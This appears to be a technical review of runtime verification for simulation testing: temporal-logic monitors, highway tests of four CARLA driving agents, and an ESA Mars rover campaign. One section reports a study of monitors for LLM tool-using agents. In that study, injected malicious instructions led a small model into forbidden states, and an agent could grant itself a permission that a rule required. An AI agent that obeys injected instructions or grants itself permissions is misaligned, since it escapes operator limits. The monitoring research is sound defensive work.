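The log contains the vehicles' positions and lanes, the ego's braking distance and the output of its collision sensor, all with timestamps. A mapping written for the use case turns each sample into true-or-false predicates, and the monitor reads only these. The predicate "goal" becomes true once the ego has travelled more than 200 metres, and "crash" becomes true when the sensor detects a collision.

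Goyal and colleagues illustrate the mapping with a car that is first in cell 6, behind the ego on the left, and later in cell 2, ahead of the ego in the ego's lane. The times and truth values below are theirs. The positions are invented to match them and assume that the ego drives at a constant 5 m/s.

| Time | Ego position | Car 1 position | Car 1 lane | Car 1 lead | In cell 6 | In cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
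| 20 s | 97.5 m | 85.5 m | Left | −12 m | True | False |
| 32 s | 157.5 m | 172.5 m | Ego's | 15 m | False | True |

The car was in cell 6 at one sample and in cell 2 at a later one, so the scenario happened. Goyal and colleagues write the scenario here as the same trap property they gave to the model checker, so testers hope for a verdict of "false", which means that the scenario occurred.

The mapping uses only the vehicles' centres, so a car whose front corner is already in the ego's path still counts as being in the next lane, presumably until its centre crosses the line.

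According to ESA, the monitor is generic, but the translation of the simulator's output has to be written for each use case. The monitor cannot detect a mistake in that translation. For example, if the mapping swapped left and right, the verdicts would look normal but apply to the wrong cells. Comparing a few recordings with the simulator's video by hand before running thousands of simulations can reveal such mistakes.

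### How a formula becomes a monitor

A monitor can be a small state machine that reads one sample at a time. The monitor for the cut-in needs three states: waiting for cell 6, waiting for cell 2, and finished. It leaves the first state when the car is in cell 6, and the second when the car is in cell 2 at any later sample. The monitor for G(¬crash) needs only two states.

Software can derive such a machine from any LTL formula, but LTL describes infinite runs and a log stops. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, solve this by considering every way in which the log could continue. The verdict is true if all continuations satisfy the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. For a formula φ, they build the monitor in five steps:

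1. Translate φ and its negation ¬φ into two Büchi automata, which are state machines that accept or reject infinite sequences.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite sequence.
3. Turn both into ordinary automata for finite sequences, with the marked states as accepting states. The automaton for φ now accepts a log if some continuation satisfies φ, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts it if some continuation violates φ.
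4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each has exactly one next state for every sample, and run them side by side. The verdict is true if the automaton for ¬φ rejects the log, false if the automaton for φ rejects it, and inconclusive if both accept.
5. Merge equivalent states to get the smallest possible monitor.

A monitor built this way gives its verdict at the earliest sample that permits one. In the worst case, its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues applied the method to a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

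### What a finite run can decide

A single collision refutes G(¬crash), but no finite log can confirm it, because the ego might crash after the recording ends. Arrival confirms F(goal), but no finite log can refute it, because the ego might still arrive later. A finite log can likewise confirm the scenario formula but not refute it.

| Formula | What a finite log can establish | Verdict if the event never occurs in the log | How the highway study counts that run |
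|---|---|---|---|
| G(¬crash) | That it is false | Inconclusive | Requirement met |
| F(goal) | That it is true | Inconclusive | Requirement broken |
| F(A ∧ X(F(B))) | That it is true | Inconclusive | Scenario not covered |

The last column replaces three inconclusive verdicts with definite ones. That is reasonable for a test with a fixed end, as long as readers take "no crash" to mean "no crash in this run". Bauer and colleagues object to using only two truth values because they are considering systems that are still running, which may violate a property later.

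Because every run stops after 100 seconds, F(goal) holds in a run only if the ego covers the 200 metres within that time. This takes 40 seconds at 5 m/s, so an agent can lose almost a minute and still pass. With a limit of 35 seconds, all four agents would fail every run. A logic with time bounds can state the deadline explicitly as F<sub>≤100</sub>(goal). A run's log is enough to decide this formula if it continues until the ego arrives or 100 seconds have passed.

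The ego can miss the deadline without making a driving error if it is stuck behind a stationary car that its route does not let it overtake. F(goal) is false in this case, but also when the ego misses the deadline because it wrongly stopped for a minute on an open road. An extra predicate that is true when a stationary car is just ahead in the ego's lane would let testers distinguish the two cases.

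The single formula (¬crash) U goal also expresses both requirements. The operator U, "until", requires the left side to hold at every step until the right side becomes true, which must happen eventually. The formula is true if a run reaches the goal without a crash and false if it crashes first, so only the runs that time out remain inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of the same form to require that no thread in a C++ program starts until initialisation has finished.

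Some requirements, such as G(cut-in → F(safe gap)), remain undecided whatever the log contains. This one requires the ego to restore a safe gap at some time after every cut-in. If the gap is still too short when the log ends, the ego might restore it later, and if the gap is safe, another car might cut in and the ego might never restore a safe gap. Engineers should give such a requirement a deadline, for instance five seconds after each cut-in.

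### NuRV and verdicts under assumptions

The monitors in VIVAS are based on NuRV (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019), an extension of the model checker nuXmv. NuRV starts from the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues and adds a model of the monitored system as a set of assumptions, so only continuations of the trace that the model permits affect the verdict.

NuRV translates φ and ¬φ into transition systems and combines each with the assumptions. For both combinations, it keeps the set of states that the system could be in, given the log so far. With each new sample it computes the possible next states, then removes those that contradict the sample and those from which no permitted infinite run continues. The verdict depends on which sets still contain a state:

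| Set for φ | Set for ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not empty | Empty | True under the assumptions |
| Empty | Not empty | False under the assumptions |
| Not empty | Not empty | Inconclusive |
| Empty | Empty | Out of model: the log contradicts the assumptions |

Assumptions about the system can let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, gives the example of a factory line that fills bottles with two ingredients at successive positions. Every bottle at the last position must contain both. In one run, a fault that the monitor cannot observe directly occurs at step 4. A monitor that has the factory model reports a violation at step 6, because in the model a bottle that misses an ingredient never gets it later. Without the model, the monitor reports the violation only at step 10, when the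 bottle reaches the last position.

An early verdict is reliable only if the monitor's assumptions hold. Suppose a highway monitor is built on the assumptions that no vehicle brakes harder than 4.6 m/s², that the ego vehicle stays in its lane and that a stationary car ahead will not move. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s with 2 metres of free road left, it needs 2.7 metres to stop, so the monitor can report G(¬crash) as false before any contact. But vehicles in CARLA can brake at up to 15 m/s², which would stop the ego vehicle in less than a metre. If it brakes that hard, it violates the first assumption and the verdict changes to "out of model".

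The simplest monitors that NuRV generates stop at the first definite verdict, so they cannot detect that the log later violates an assumption. Testers who rely on assumptions need the monitors that continue past that verdict.

As it stands, the symbolic highway model would be a poor source of assumptions for a monitor. Its 7-metre rule excludes collisions in the ego's lane, so a monitor that assumed the rule would treat them as impossible. If "crash" covered only those collisions, the monitor would report G(¬crash) as true from the first sample, and after a crash its verdict would be out of model instead of false. Goyal and colleagues do not list the constraints their monitor takes from the environment model. Anyone rebuilding the experiment should leave the 7-metre rule out of the monitor.

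In other projects, the monitor is meant to detect broken assumptions. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses one environment model first to model-check an agent and then to monitor whether reality matches the model. In its cruise-control example, the model might include the assumption that a driver never presses the accelerator and the brake together. If a real driver does so, the earlier proof no longer applies, and the monitor can report this.

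Monitoring adds almost no time to a simulation campaign. NuRV generated monitors for 55 specification patterns in under half a second. Cimatti and colleagues timed the Java monitors for 37 patterns, and these typically took about a quarter of a second to read 10 million samples.

The monitor itself can contain errors. Cimatti and colleagues can export a generated monitor as an SMV module and use nuXmv to check that its verdicts agree with the formula. The highway properties use only true-or-false predicates, so a finite-state monitor is enough. Assumptions about real-valued speeds and distances, as in the braking example, need the extension described in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021). According to the tool's web page, *NuRV* (Fondazione Bruno Kessler, 2023), version 1.9.1 fixed a serious bug in that part of the software,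 which had caused wrong verdicts for certain rare properties.

### When a scenario counts too easily

The operator X is one reason the compliance check is looser than the abstract scenario. In the symbolic model, X means one second later, but in a log it means the next sample, which is a twentieth of a second later if the simulator records 20 samples per second.

This is harmless as long as A and B cannot both hold at the same time, since no car moves from behind the ego to in front of it in a twentieth of a second. But the 3-metre margin at each end of every cell makes neighbouring cells overlap by 6 metres during the check. In the left lane, cells 4 and 6 overlap between 4 and 10 metres behind the ego. At 5 m/s, cells 1 and 4 overlap between 6.7 and 12.7 metres ahead of it.

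A car that stays 6 metres behind the ego in the left lane is therefore both "beside" and "behind". The scenario "beside on the left, later behind on the left" and its reverse are both complete after two samples, although the car has not moved relative to the ego.

Lanes do not overlap, so widening the cells does not remove a scenario's lane changes, but it can remove other features. In the double cut-in, only one of the two cars should be ahead of the ego at first. With the widened cells, two cars that are both 8 metres ahead in their lanes also match this first configuration, even though they are level with each other.

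The published formulas imply these overlaps, but the software may handle them differently. If it stores a single cell number for each car, the cell it assigns in an overlap depends on the order in which it tests the two cells. Goyal and colleagues do not describe a rule for choosing between them, and their coverage counts do not show how many runs depended on the overlap.

A stricter formula would help:

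F(A ∧ ¬B ∧ X(F(B ∧ ¬A)))

It requires a moment when only the first configuration holds and a later one when only the second does. The steady car 6 metres behind would no longer count. A car that hovers around the edge of the overlap could still count, so testers might also require each configuration to last a full second.

Keeping only one sample per second would restore the original meaning of X, but a brief collision could fall between two kept samples, so the program that thins out the log would have to carry any collision over to the next sample it keeps. Another solution is a logic that refers to seconds instead of samples. Bauer and colleagues also construct monitors for a timed version of LTL, and Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) extend assumption-based monitoring to continuous time.

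### Which collisions count

Goyal and colleagues count a collision against the ego only if the ego hits a car in front of it in its own lane. They ignore collisions between other cars and collisions in which another car hits the ego from behind. They leave out the second kind because the driver in front is generally not at fault under typical road rules, and because the run would no longer follow the intended scenario after such a crash.

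The first reason is stronger in this study than it would be on a real road, because the other cars do not brake for obstacles and would run into an ego that had stopped for a good reason. But a driving agent can also cause a rear-end collision by braking hard for no reason, and G(¬crash) cannot expose that fault. TCP, one of the four agents, stops whenever another vehicle comes alongside. A separate requirement could cover this behaviour, for example that the ego brakes hard only when something is close ahead.

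The second reason applies only if the collision comes before the scenario is complete. The scenario is complete once both configurations have occurred, and a later collision does not change that.

The restriction to cars in front also needs a precise definition, which the papers do not give. The collision sensor detects contact, so the mapping has to use the cars' positions to determine which one was in front. During a cut-in, a car can hit the ego's front corner while its centre is still in the next lane. A literal reading of "in its own lane" would exclude that collision, although a cut-in test should find it.

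### Measuring how close a run came to failing

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish an ego that stopped half a metre behind another car from one that stayed 20 metres away. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, can make this distinction. Its predicates are inequalities over measured quantities, such as "gap > 0", and its temporal operators can have time bounds. Later work added a score called robustness, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. Its size shows by how much. The rules are short:

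- The robustness of x > c is x − c.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" the larger.
- G takes the smallest score over time, and F the largest.

The robustness of G(gap > 0) is therefore the smallest gap in the run, which is 0.5 for the ego that stopped half a metre short. If an ego gets stuck after 150 metres, the requirement to travel more than 200 metres within 100 seconds has a robustness of −50. Bayesian optimisation can use these numbers as its score.

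The score would also be useful for scenario compliance. At 5 m/s, the widened cell 2 begins 6.7 metres ahead of the ego. If the other car enters the ego's lane but gets only 5.2 metres ahead, it misses the cell by 1.5 metres, and a small change to its starting position may be enough to bring it into the cell. If it misses by 20 metres, the commands probably need to change.

The robustness of a G formula depends only on the worst moment, so one brief close approach gets the same score as a minute of tailgating at that distance. When a formula combines several requirements, engineers have to put them on a common scale, or a shortfall of 50 metres in distance travelled will hide a gap of a few centimetres. Every collision brings the gap to about zero, so a light scrape gets the same score as a violent impact unless the formula includes the impact speed. Goyal and colleagues report only true-or-false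 results for the highway.

### Monitoring simulated language-model agents

The same kind of monitoring works for agents that act by calling software tools. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) monitored simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. Their simulator tracks a map, the casualty records and the permissions commanders have issued. Each tool call becomes an event in the trace.

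A single call rarely breaks a rule on its own. For example, an aircraft is allowed to carry ammunition, fly under the protective medical marking or cross the front line, but not to do all three at once. The software therefore combines three monitors. A spatial monitor computes where aircraft can fly and where records can travel. A temporal monitor checks the order of events and whether they meet deadlines, such as a launch within an hour of an urgent casualty report. The third monitor searches free text for key words, such as "ammunition" in a cargo description. Because a key word is weak evidence, this monitor can return "presumably violated". The overall verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts.

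VIVAS checks a recording after the run, whereas these monitors check each proposed call before the software carries it out. The software applies the call to a copy of the simulated world, evaluates the rules there, and carries out the call only if the verdict permits it.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs for each of the two military settings. All the attacks succeeded without monitoring. With a single monitor, 78% succeeded, and with the best pair, 33% did. When the software used all three monitors and also blocked presumed violations, it stopped every attack and blocked no harmless runs. The three monitors also stopped every attack in 400 randomised scenarios per setting, while the best pair missed 27.7%. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the same researchers designed both the rules and the attacks.

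Most of the evidence comes from tests without a language model. In the largest experiment with an agent that could react to refusals, a scripted planner ran 400 evacuations. The planner broke the rules in 77% of evacuations without the monitors and in none with them. With the monitors, deliveries of casualty records fell from 100% to 85%, because the planner could not reach any permitted facility in the other 60 cases. The test with a language model used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, with 12 runs per condition. Given an injected malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 runs without the monitors and in none with them. With so few runs, the true failure rate with monitors could be as high as 24%.

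The rules avoid the finite-trace problem because they refer only to the past and the present. "Every launch must follow a clearance" is decided at each launch, and nothing later can change the verdict. However, the framework cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", the counterpart of F(goal). An agent that did nothing would break none of the rules, so Kekatos and colleagues had to measure deliveries separately.

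They also faced a version of the problem with X. One tool call can change several facts at once, and a monitor that treated those changes as successive steps would distort every time limit, so they gave all the changes from one call the same timestamp.

The most serious defects were outside the formulas. Three tools could place a casualty record on a forbidden computer without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. Kekatos and colleagues changed the software to accept permissions only from someone other than the agent. They also added a test that tries to place a record on a forbidden computer with each of the five relevant tools. The test passes only if the monitor blocks every attempt.

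## What the tests of four driving agents found

Goyal and colleagues tested one driving agent on the highway scenarios in 2023 and four in 2025. In the 2025 study, three of the agents hit a car in front of them in 13 to 15% of their runs. The fourth crashed in only 1% of its runs, largely because it kept stopping.

### The 2023 study: one agent at noon

The first study covered only Interfuser, then the highest-ranked open-source agent on CARLA's public leaderboard. Goyal and colleagues had also tried two others, TCP and LAV. They considered TCP too cautious for a useful test because it stops whenever another car comes alongside. LAV changed lanes unpredictably at the start of a run, so they would have had to adjust the other cars' positions for every scenario.

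Interfuser drove each of the 144 scenarios three times in clear noon weather, with the other cars starting 3.5 metres behind it, level with it or 3.5 metres ahead. Of the scenarios, 81 happened in at least one of these 432 runs. In 25 of those 81, Interfuser also hit a car in front during a run in which the scenario happened. There was only one such run for each of the 25, so moving the other cars' starting position by 3.5 metres was enough to remove either the crash or the scenario.

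Interfuser crashed at least once in 61 scenarios. The figure of 25 excludes the 36 scenarios in which it crashed only in runs where the traffic departed from the plan.

### Four agents and 6,912 runs

In the 2025 study, Goyal and colleagues tested TCP and LAV again and added TF++ WP Ensemble, a version of the TransFuser++ agent. All four agents date from 2022 or 2023, and at the time they ranked 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 6th on the leaderboard.

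| Agent | Sensors | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 3 cameras, laser scanner | Builds a readable description of the scene and uses it to keep the controls within limits it considers safe |
| TCP | 1 camera | Predicts both a path and a series of control commands, then combines them |
| TF++ | 1 camera, laser scanner | Estimates how uncertain it is about the right speed and slows down accordingly |
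| LAV | 3 cameras, laser scanner | Learned to drive from the behaviour of every vehicle in its training data, not only the one carrying the sensors |

Each agent drove every scenario in all 12 combinations of weather and starting position. A run is compliant if the planned scenario happened.

| Result | Interfuser | TCP | TF++ | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that happened at least once, of 144 | 90 | 64 | 86 | 35 |
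| Compliant runs, of 1,728 | 816 | 235 | 610 | 231 |
| Runs with a crash | 253 | 19 | 228 | 222 |
| Runs that missed the goal | 229 | 1,020 | 230 | 743 |
| Scenarios with a crash in a compliant run | 32 | 1 | 24 | 5 |

The paper also gives the counts for each of the 12 combinations, and two of its totals don't match them. TCP's missed goals add up to 1,071, not the stated 1,020, and Interfuser's compliant runs with a crash add up to 82, not the stated 81. Neither difference affects the conclusions. The sums below use the counts for each combination.

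### One success in twelve is enough

A scenario counts as covered if it happened in at least one of its 12 runs. TCP and LAV had almost the same number of compliant runs, 235 and 231, but TCP covered 64 scenarios and LAV only 35. TCP averaged fewer than four compliant runs per covered scenario, LAV nearly seven, and Interfuser nine.

Extra runs can raise a coverage count but never lower it. Interfuser covered 90 scenarios, or 62.5% of the list, but only 47% of its runs were compliant. Engineers need the coverage figure to know whether a scenario can occur at all, but the compliance rate is more useful for planning because it indicates how many runs a tester is likely to waste.

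The bottom row of the results has the same weakness, and it leaves out most of the crashes. About two thirds of the crashes by Interfuser and TF++, and 204 of LAV's 222 crashes, came in runs where the planned scenario did not happen. Some of these crashes may have kept the scenario from happening. Engineers who looked only at compliant runs would miss most of the driving failures in the data.

### Why TCP looks safe

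TCP had by far the best collision record, with 19 crashes in 1,728 runs, but it failed to reach the goal in about 60% of its runs.

TCP missed goals because it tends to stop beside other cars. When all three vehicles started side by side, with the ego vehicle in the middle, TCP missed the goal in 440 of 576 runs. It missed the goal in 344 runs when the other cars started ahead and in 287 when they started behind.

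A fairer comparison counts the runs in which an agent reached the goal without hitting a car in front:

| Agent | Reached the goal without a crash | Share of 1,728 runs |
|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 1,306 | 76% |
| Interfuser | 1,305 | 76% |
| LAV | 919 | 53% |
| TCP | 646 | 37% |

No agent could have reached 100%, because in some scenarios a car parked in the ego's lane makes the goal unreachable. Interfuser missed the goal in 18 to 21 of the 144 scenarios under each of the 12 combinations, and TF++ in 18 to 23. Because these counts vary so little, the same 18 or so scenarios probably end with a parked car in the way. If so, stopping was the right decision in those scenarios, and the practical maximum is about 87%.

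LAV missed the goal in 55 to 74 scenarios under each combination. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to other cars blocking its route, but those cars received the same commands in Interfuser's runs and blocked the way far less often, so most of the difference must come from LAV's own driving. Its lane changes at the start are a likely cause. These lane changes also make its crash count harder to interpret, because the study's definition of a crash assumes the ego stays in its lane.

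Current benchmarks can still reward an agent for standing still. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the comfort score in Bench2Drive, the most widely used CARLA benchmark. The score is the share of one-second pieces of a drive that stay within limits on acceleration, jerk and turning, so a stationary car passes every second. Across eight driving models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors in the score and measured comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

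### Starting position mattered more than weather

Adding up the crashes by starting position and by weather shows which made more difference. Each agent had 576 runs from each starting position and 432 in each weather setting.

| Crashes | Others start 4 m behind | Level | 4 m ahead | Wet morning | Sunset | Clear noon | Night rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 160 | 55 | 38 | 67 | 55 | 69 | 62 |
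| TCP | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| TF++ | 195 | 14 | 19 | 61 | 59 | 58 | 50 |
| LAV | 77 | 92 | 53 | 55 | 60 | 51 | 56 |

Interfuser crashed in 28% of the runs in which the other cars started behind it, and in 7% when they started ahead. Its crash rate varied only from 13% to 16% across weather settings. Starting position made an even bigger difference for TF++, which crashed in 34% of runs when the other cars started behind it and in 2% when they started level with it. Cars that start further back cut in closer to the agent's car, and both agents evidently handle that badly.

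The crash totals therefore depend heavily on which starting positions the testers chose. Interfuser and TF++ had similar totals, with 253 and 228 crashes. If the testers had used only the level start, TF++ would have had 14 crashes and Interfuser 55. If they had started every run with the other cars behind, TF++ would have had the most crashes of all four agents. The study gives no reason to treat either position as more typical of real traffic, so its results don't show which agent is safer.

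The repeated runs also provide less independent evidence than a reader might assume from their number. TF++ crashed in compliant runs of 24 scenarios. The runs at sunset with the other cars behind revealed 23 of these, and the remaining 1,584 runs added only one more. Most of its 85 compliant crashes are probably repeats of about two dozen situations in different light.

### Testing the remarks about weather

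Goyal and colleagues' crash counts only weakly support their statement that adverse weather challenges the agents' perception and occasionally leads to collisions. Interfuser crashed most often at clear noon, the setting they describe as ideal, and TF++ crashed least in night rain.

Differences this small could be due to chance. If every run had the same 15% chance of a crash, the number of crashes in 432 runs would typically differ from its average by about seven. Interfuser's four counts average 63, and the one furthest from that average differs by eight. This is a rough test, because the same scenarios recur in each weather setting. Comparing the weather settings scenario by scenario would be more sensitive, but that can't be done from the published totals.

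Goyal and colleagues report higher crash rates for LAV in adverse weather than at clear noon, and call its decisions highly sensitive to weather, but that description is hard to defend on these numbers. Crashes rose from 51 at noon to between 55 and 60 in the other settings, and the highest count came from the dry "sunset" setting. LAV's other results barely changed, with 57 to 59 compliant runs and 183 to 190 missed goals in each weather setting.

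They also conclude that TF++ makes significantly different decisions in different weather, because it covered nearly as many scenarios as Interfuser (86 against 90) with far fewer compliant runs. But the number of compliant runs for TF++ barely changed with the weather, staying between 150 and 155, while it varied more with the starting position, from 235 to 200 to 175. A simpler explanation is that different starting positions produced different scenarios. The totals can't rule out that the weather changed which scenarios happened without changing how many, but the downloadable data may make it possible to check.

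Weather clearly affected only TCP, and it affected compliance more than crashes. TCP had 78 compliant runs at clear noon, 67 in night rain, 55 at sunset and only 35 on the wet morning, when it drove towards a low sun over reflecting puddles. TCP is also the only agent without a laser scanner. CARLA's weather does not affect laser scanners, which would explain why the other three agents' results were so steady, although TCP differs from them in other ways too.

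Nine of TCP's 19 crashes happened in night rain, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign that its perception is vulnerable. In eight of those nine, the other cars started behind it. With the cars in that position, TCP crashed only four times at sunset, though it probably drove about as much as in night rain, since it missed the goal 55 times in each. The difference between four and eight crashes is suggestive, but repeat runs could easily reverse it.

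### Comparing 2023 with 2025

Interfuser covered 81 scenarios in the first study and 90 in the second, which looks like progress. But it had three chances at each scenario in 2023 and 12 in 2025. The only reasonable comparison uses the noon runs alone:

| Other cars' start | Scenarios that happened, 2023 | 2025 | Crashes, 2023 | 2025 | Compliant runs with a crash, 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
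| Behind | 45 | 54 | 54 | 44 | 19 | 16 |
| Level | 73 | 73 | 17 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Ahead | 68 | 77 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Even here, only the level start matches exactly, and the results in that row are almost the same. Compliant runs across all three rows rose from 186 to 204 of 432 (43% to 47%). Changes other than the new grid cells could also explain this modest gain.

The row with nearly equal crash totals is also mildly reassuring about reliability, because both campaigns used newly generated witness traces. However, we cannot tell from the totals whether the crashes occurred in the same scenarios.

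### One crash, scene by scene

Goyal and colleagues describe one of Interfuser's crashes in detail. It happened during the double cut-in, in night rain with a level start.

1. The three vehicles stand side by side, with the ego in the middle.
2. The other cars pull away faster than the ego. Car 1 gets ahead on the left while car 2 is still beside the ego on the right, so the first configuration has occurred.
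3. Car 1 moves into the ego's lane. Car 2 starts to do the same from the right, very close to the ego.
4. Car 2 continues its lane change and collides with the ego.
5. Both cars complete their lane changes and end up ahead. The second configuration has now occurred too, and the run counts as compliant.

The ego's log shows that it was not braking and its throttle was at 75% of the maximum when car 2 had already entered its lane. Interfuser had located car 1 correctly and calculated that it could safely keep going. It braked only after the collision.

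These records show that Interfuser accelerated when it should have been braking, but not why. It may have failed to detect car 2 in the dark, or detected it and wrongly predicted that it would pull clear. Its safety limits may also have allowed too small a gap. Choosing between these explanations would require the perception system's output for car 2, but Goyal and colleagues report it only for car 1.

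It is also unclear whether braking would have prevented the collision, or whether a human driver could have avoided it. The paper does not give the distance between the vehicles when car 2 entered the lane, and car 2 followed its commands without avoiding anything in its way.

Interfuser's 2023 crash into a car that was slowly leaving its lane is stronger evidence of a perception error. Goyal and colleagues found that the agent appeared to have misjudged the car's position, and that it kept the throttle on for more than two seconds before the impact. At 5 m/s, it would have travelled over 10 metres in that time, which is ample room to stop. The crash happened at noon in clear weather, so Interfuser can make such a mistake without darkness or rain.

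Testers could narrow down the cause by repeating the run with the true positions of the other cars in place of Interfuser's estimates. If Interfuser still crashed, the fault would lie in planning or control. If it stopped in time, perception would be the likely cause. They would need to run both versions several times.

The fault could also come from the training data. Many CARLA agents learn by imitating an expert program that reads the exact positions and speeds of all vehicles from the simulator. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that such an expert can drive with very small safety margins, which are dangerous for a student that has to estimate those positions and speeds from its sensors. They changed the expert so that it also brakes for nearby hazards that are not on a predicted collision course, drives more slowly in poor visibility and ignores vehicles that the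 student cannot see. They then retrained a later version of TF++ on the new demonstrations without changing the network. Its score on a benchmark of long routes rose from 22.5 to 34. An agent that brakes too late may therefore have learned to do so from the expert, even if its perception is good.

### How newer agents compare

CARLA agents have improved considerably since these tests. The benchmark *Bench2Drive* covers 44 kinds of traffic situation, including cut-ins. Each of its 220 test routes is about 150 metres long and contains one situation. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction.

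*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists scores for TCP and for a later version of TF++. Nguyen and colleagues built TF++'s successor, TransFuser v6. The highest score published as of November 2026 is in *ROSE-Drive* (2026), in which Huang, Wang and colleagues added a layer of software to existing driving models.

| System | Driving score | Success rate |
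|---|---|---|
| TCP | 40.7 | 15% |
| TF++, later version | 84.2 | 67% |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 87% |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 97.7 | 93% |

TCP is far behind TF++ here, as it was on the highway. ROSE-Drive adds components to a driving model without changing the model itself. A small vision-language model identifies tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle, and separate driving routines can then take over the speed, the steering or both until the task is finished. A safety filter checks every command. ROSE-Drive raised TF++'s score from 84.2 to 96.1. AutoMoT scored 97.7, slightly higher than PDM-Lite, an expert program that reads the true state of the traffic from the simulator.

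Part of that gain comes from tuning on the benchmark, because Huang and colleagues used some of its routes to develop their system. On the routes they set aside, AutoMoT alone scored 97.6, and ROSE-Drive raised this only to 97.9. On a newer set of routes, the gain on those set aside was much larger, from 87.2 to 98.4.

Claims to lead the field also need checking against other papers. In July 2026, Shi, Cai and colleagues claimed in *CLEAR* that their Bench2Drive score of 86.8 was a new best, but Nguyen and colleagues had reported 95 seven months earlier.

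An agent can score well on short routes and badly on long ones. TransFuser v6 scored 62 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on routes averaging 12 kilometres, in a town not used in its training. There it scored 4 on a distance-adjusted version of the driving score, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues included a simple baseline in their tests, a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next point of the route. It scored 48.6 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, within five points of two well-known driving models. The highway study has no such baseline, though one would be easy to add. It would show how many crashes the traffic causes when the ego vehicle does nothing to avoid them. An agent that crashed about as often would have gained little from its cameras.

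## What the tests of a simulated Mars rover found

Before using VIVAS to test driving agents, its developers tried it on a simulated Mars rover. They ran three campaigns, which tested the rover's use of time and power, its ability to notice unusual objects, and its ability to interrupt a plan to examine one. In the second, the rover found 60 of 108 objects (56%), although its detector alone was specified at 80%.

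### A planner and two learned components

The rover runs in the 3DROV simulator, with models from the ExoMars mission. The team kept the models of the rover's power supply and temperatures, removed instruments the tests did not need, and connected the control software to a planner and a network that analyses images.

The planner and the estimator of warm-up times come from an earlier ESA project led by Trasys. Kapellos (2022), in *ROBDT Executive Summary Report*, uses a day of drilling to show why the planner needs these estimates. The rover wakes when its solar panels deliver more than 20 watts, warms up the units it needs for driving and travels to a rock outcrop. There it warms up the drill, takes a sample from a depth of 10 centimetres, photographs its surroundings and sends the data to an orbiter, all within one Martian day. Warm-up times vary over the day, so a drive that takes longer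 than planned can make the estimate for the drill wrong. The planner therefore requests a new estimate from the learned component while building the plan.

The estimator learned from examples covering different places, seasons, times of day, air temperatures and conditions such as dust. The correct answers for these examples came from a formula engineers had worked out while designing the rover, not from measurements on Mars, so any error in the formula carries over to the estimator.

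The image network is a convolutional autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It trains only on ordinary terrain, so it should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly. According to ESA, it processes each image as follows:

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 112 by 112 pixels.
2. The network compresses each patch from 37,632 numbers to 588 and then reconstructs it.
3. A measure of structural similarity compares the reconstruction with the original and gives the patch a novelty score.
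4. If the highest score in the image is above 0.25, the software flags the image and reports the position of that patch.

Because the software reports only one patch per image, an odd-looking rock can hide a real discovery in the same picture.

The network has just 2,938 parameters. The six layers that ESA lists would have 2,854 if they used the common 3 × 3 filters. Another 3 × 3 layer with three input and three output channels would add the missing 84, so a rebuilt network would probably need it too.

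A known weakness of autoencoders in this task is that they can learn to rebuild unfamiliar objects too. *VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on real pictures from NASA's Curiosity rover. These methods compare features from a pretrained network instead of rebuilding the picture. The best one gave a novel image a higher score than an ordinary one 81% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best autoencoder in an earlier study. A different detector might improve the ESA rover, although its simulated terrain and objects differ from those in Curiosity's pictures.

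### Plans with and without the estimator

For the resource campaign, the team checked whether the rover could complete its plan with the time and power available, and how long the plan took. They ran the rover with and without the learned estimator. They also repeated the same goals with different starting times, soils and locations.

The estimates of time and resources were adequate when the rover only had to collect a sample, but too high when it also had to drive, especially in good light. Durations and power consumption were correct for every soil type. Location mattered only because some places get more light than others.

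ESA suggests retraining the warm-up estimator on longer drives and checking the calculation of solar power, which probably underestimates what the panels deliver in full sun. Retraining the estimator would not correct an error in the solar calculation. The runs without the estimator could help to locate the fault. If the plans from those runs also reserve too much power in bright light, the fault is outside the estimator. ESA does not publish that comparison or the size of the overestimates.

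The soil result also provides little information about the estimator, because the estimator does not take soil as an input. Soil affects how long drilling takes, so the result mostly concerns other parts of the planning model.

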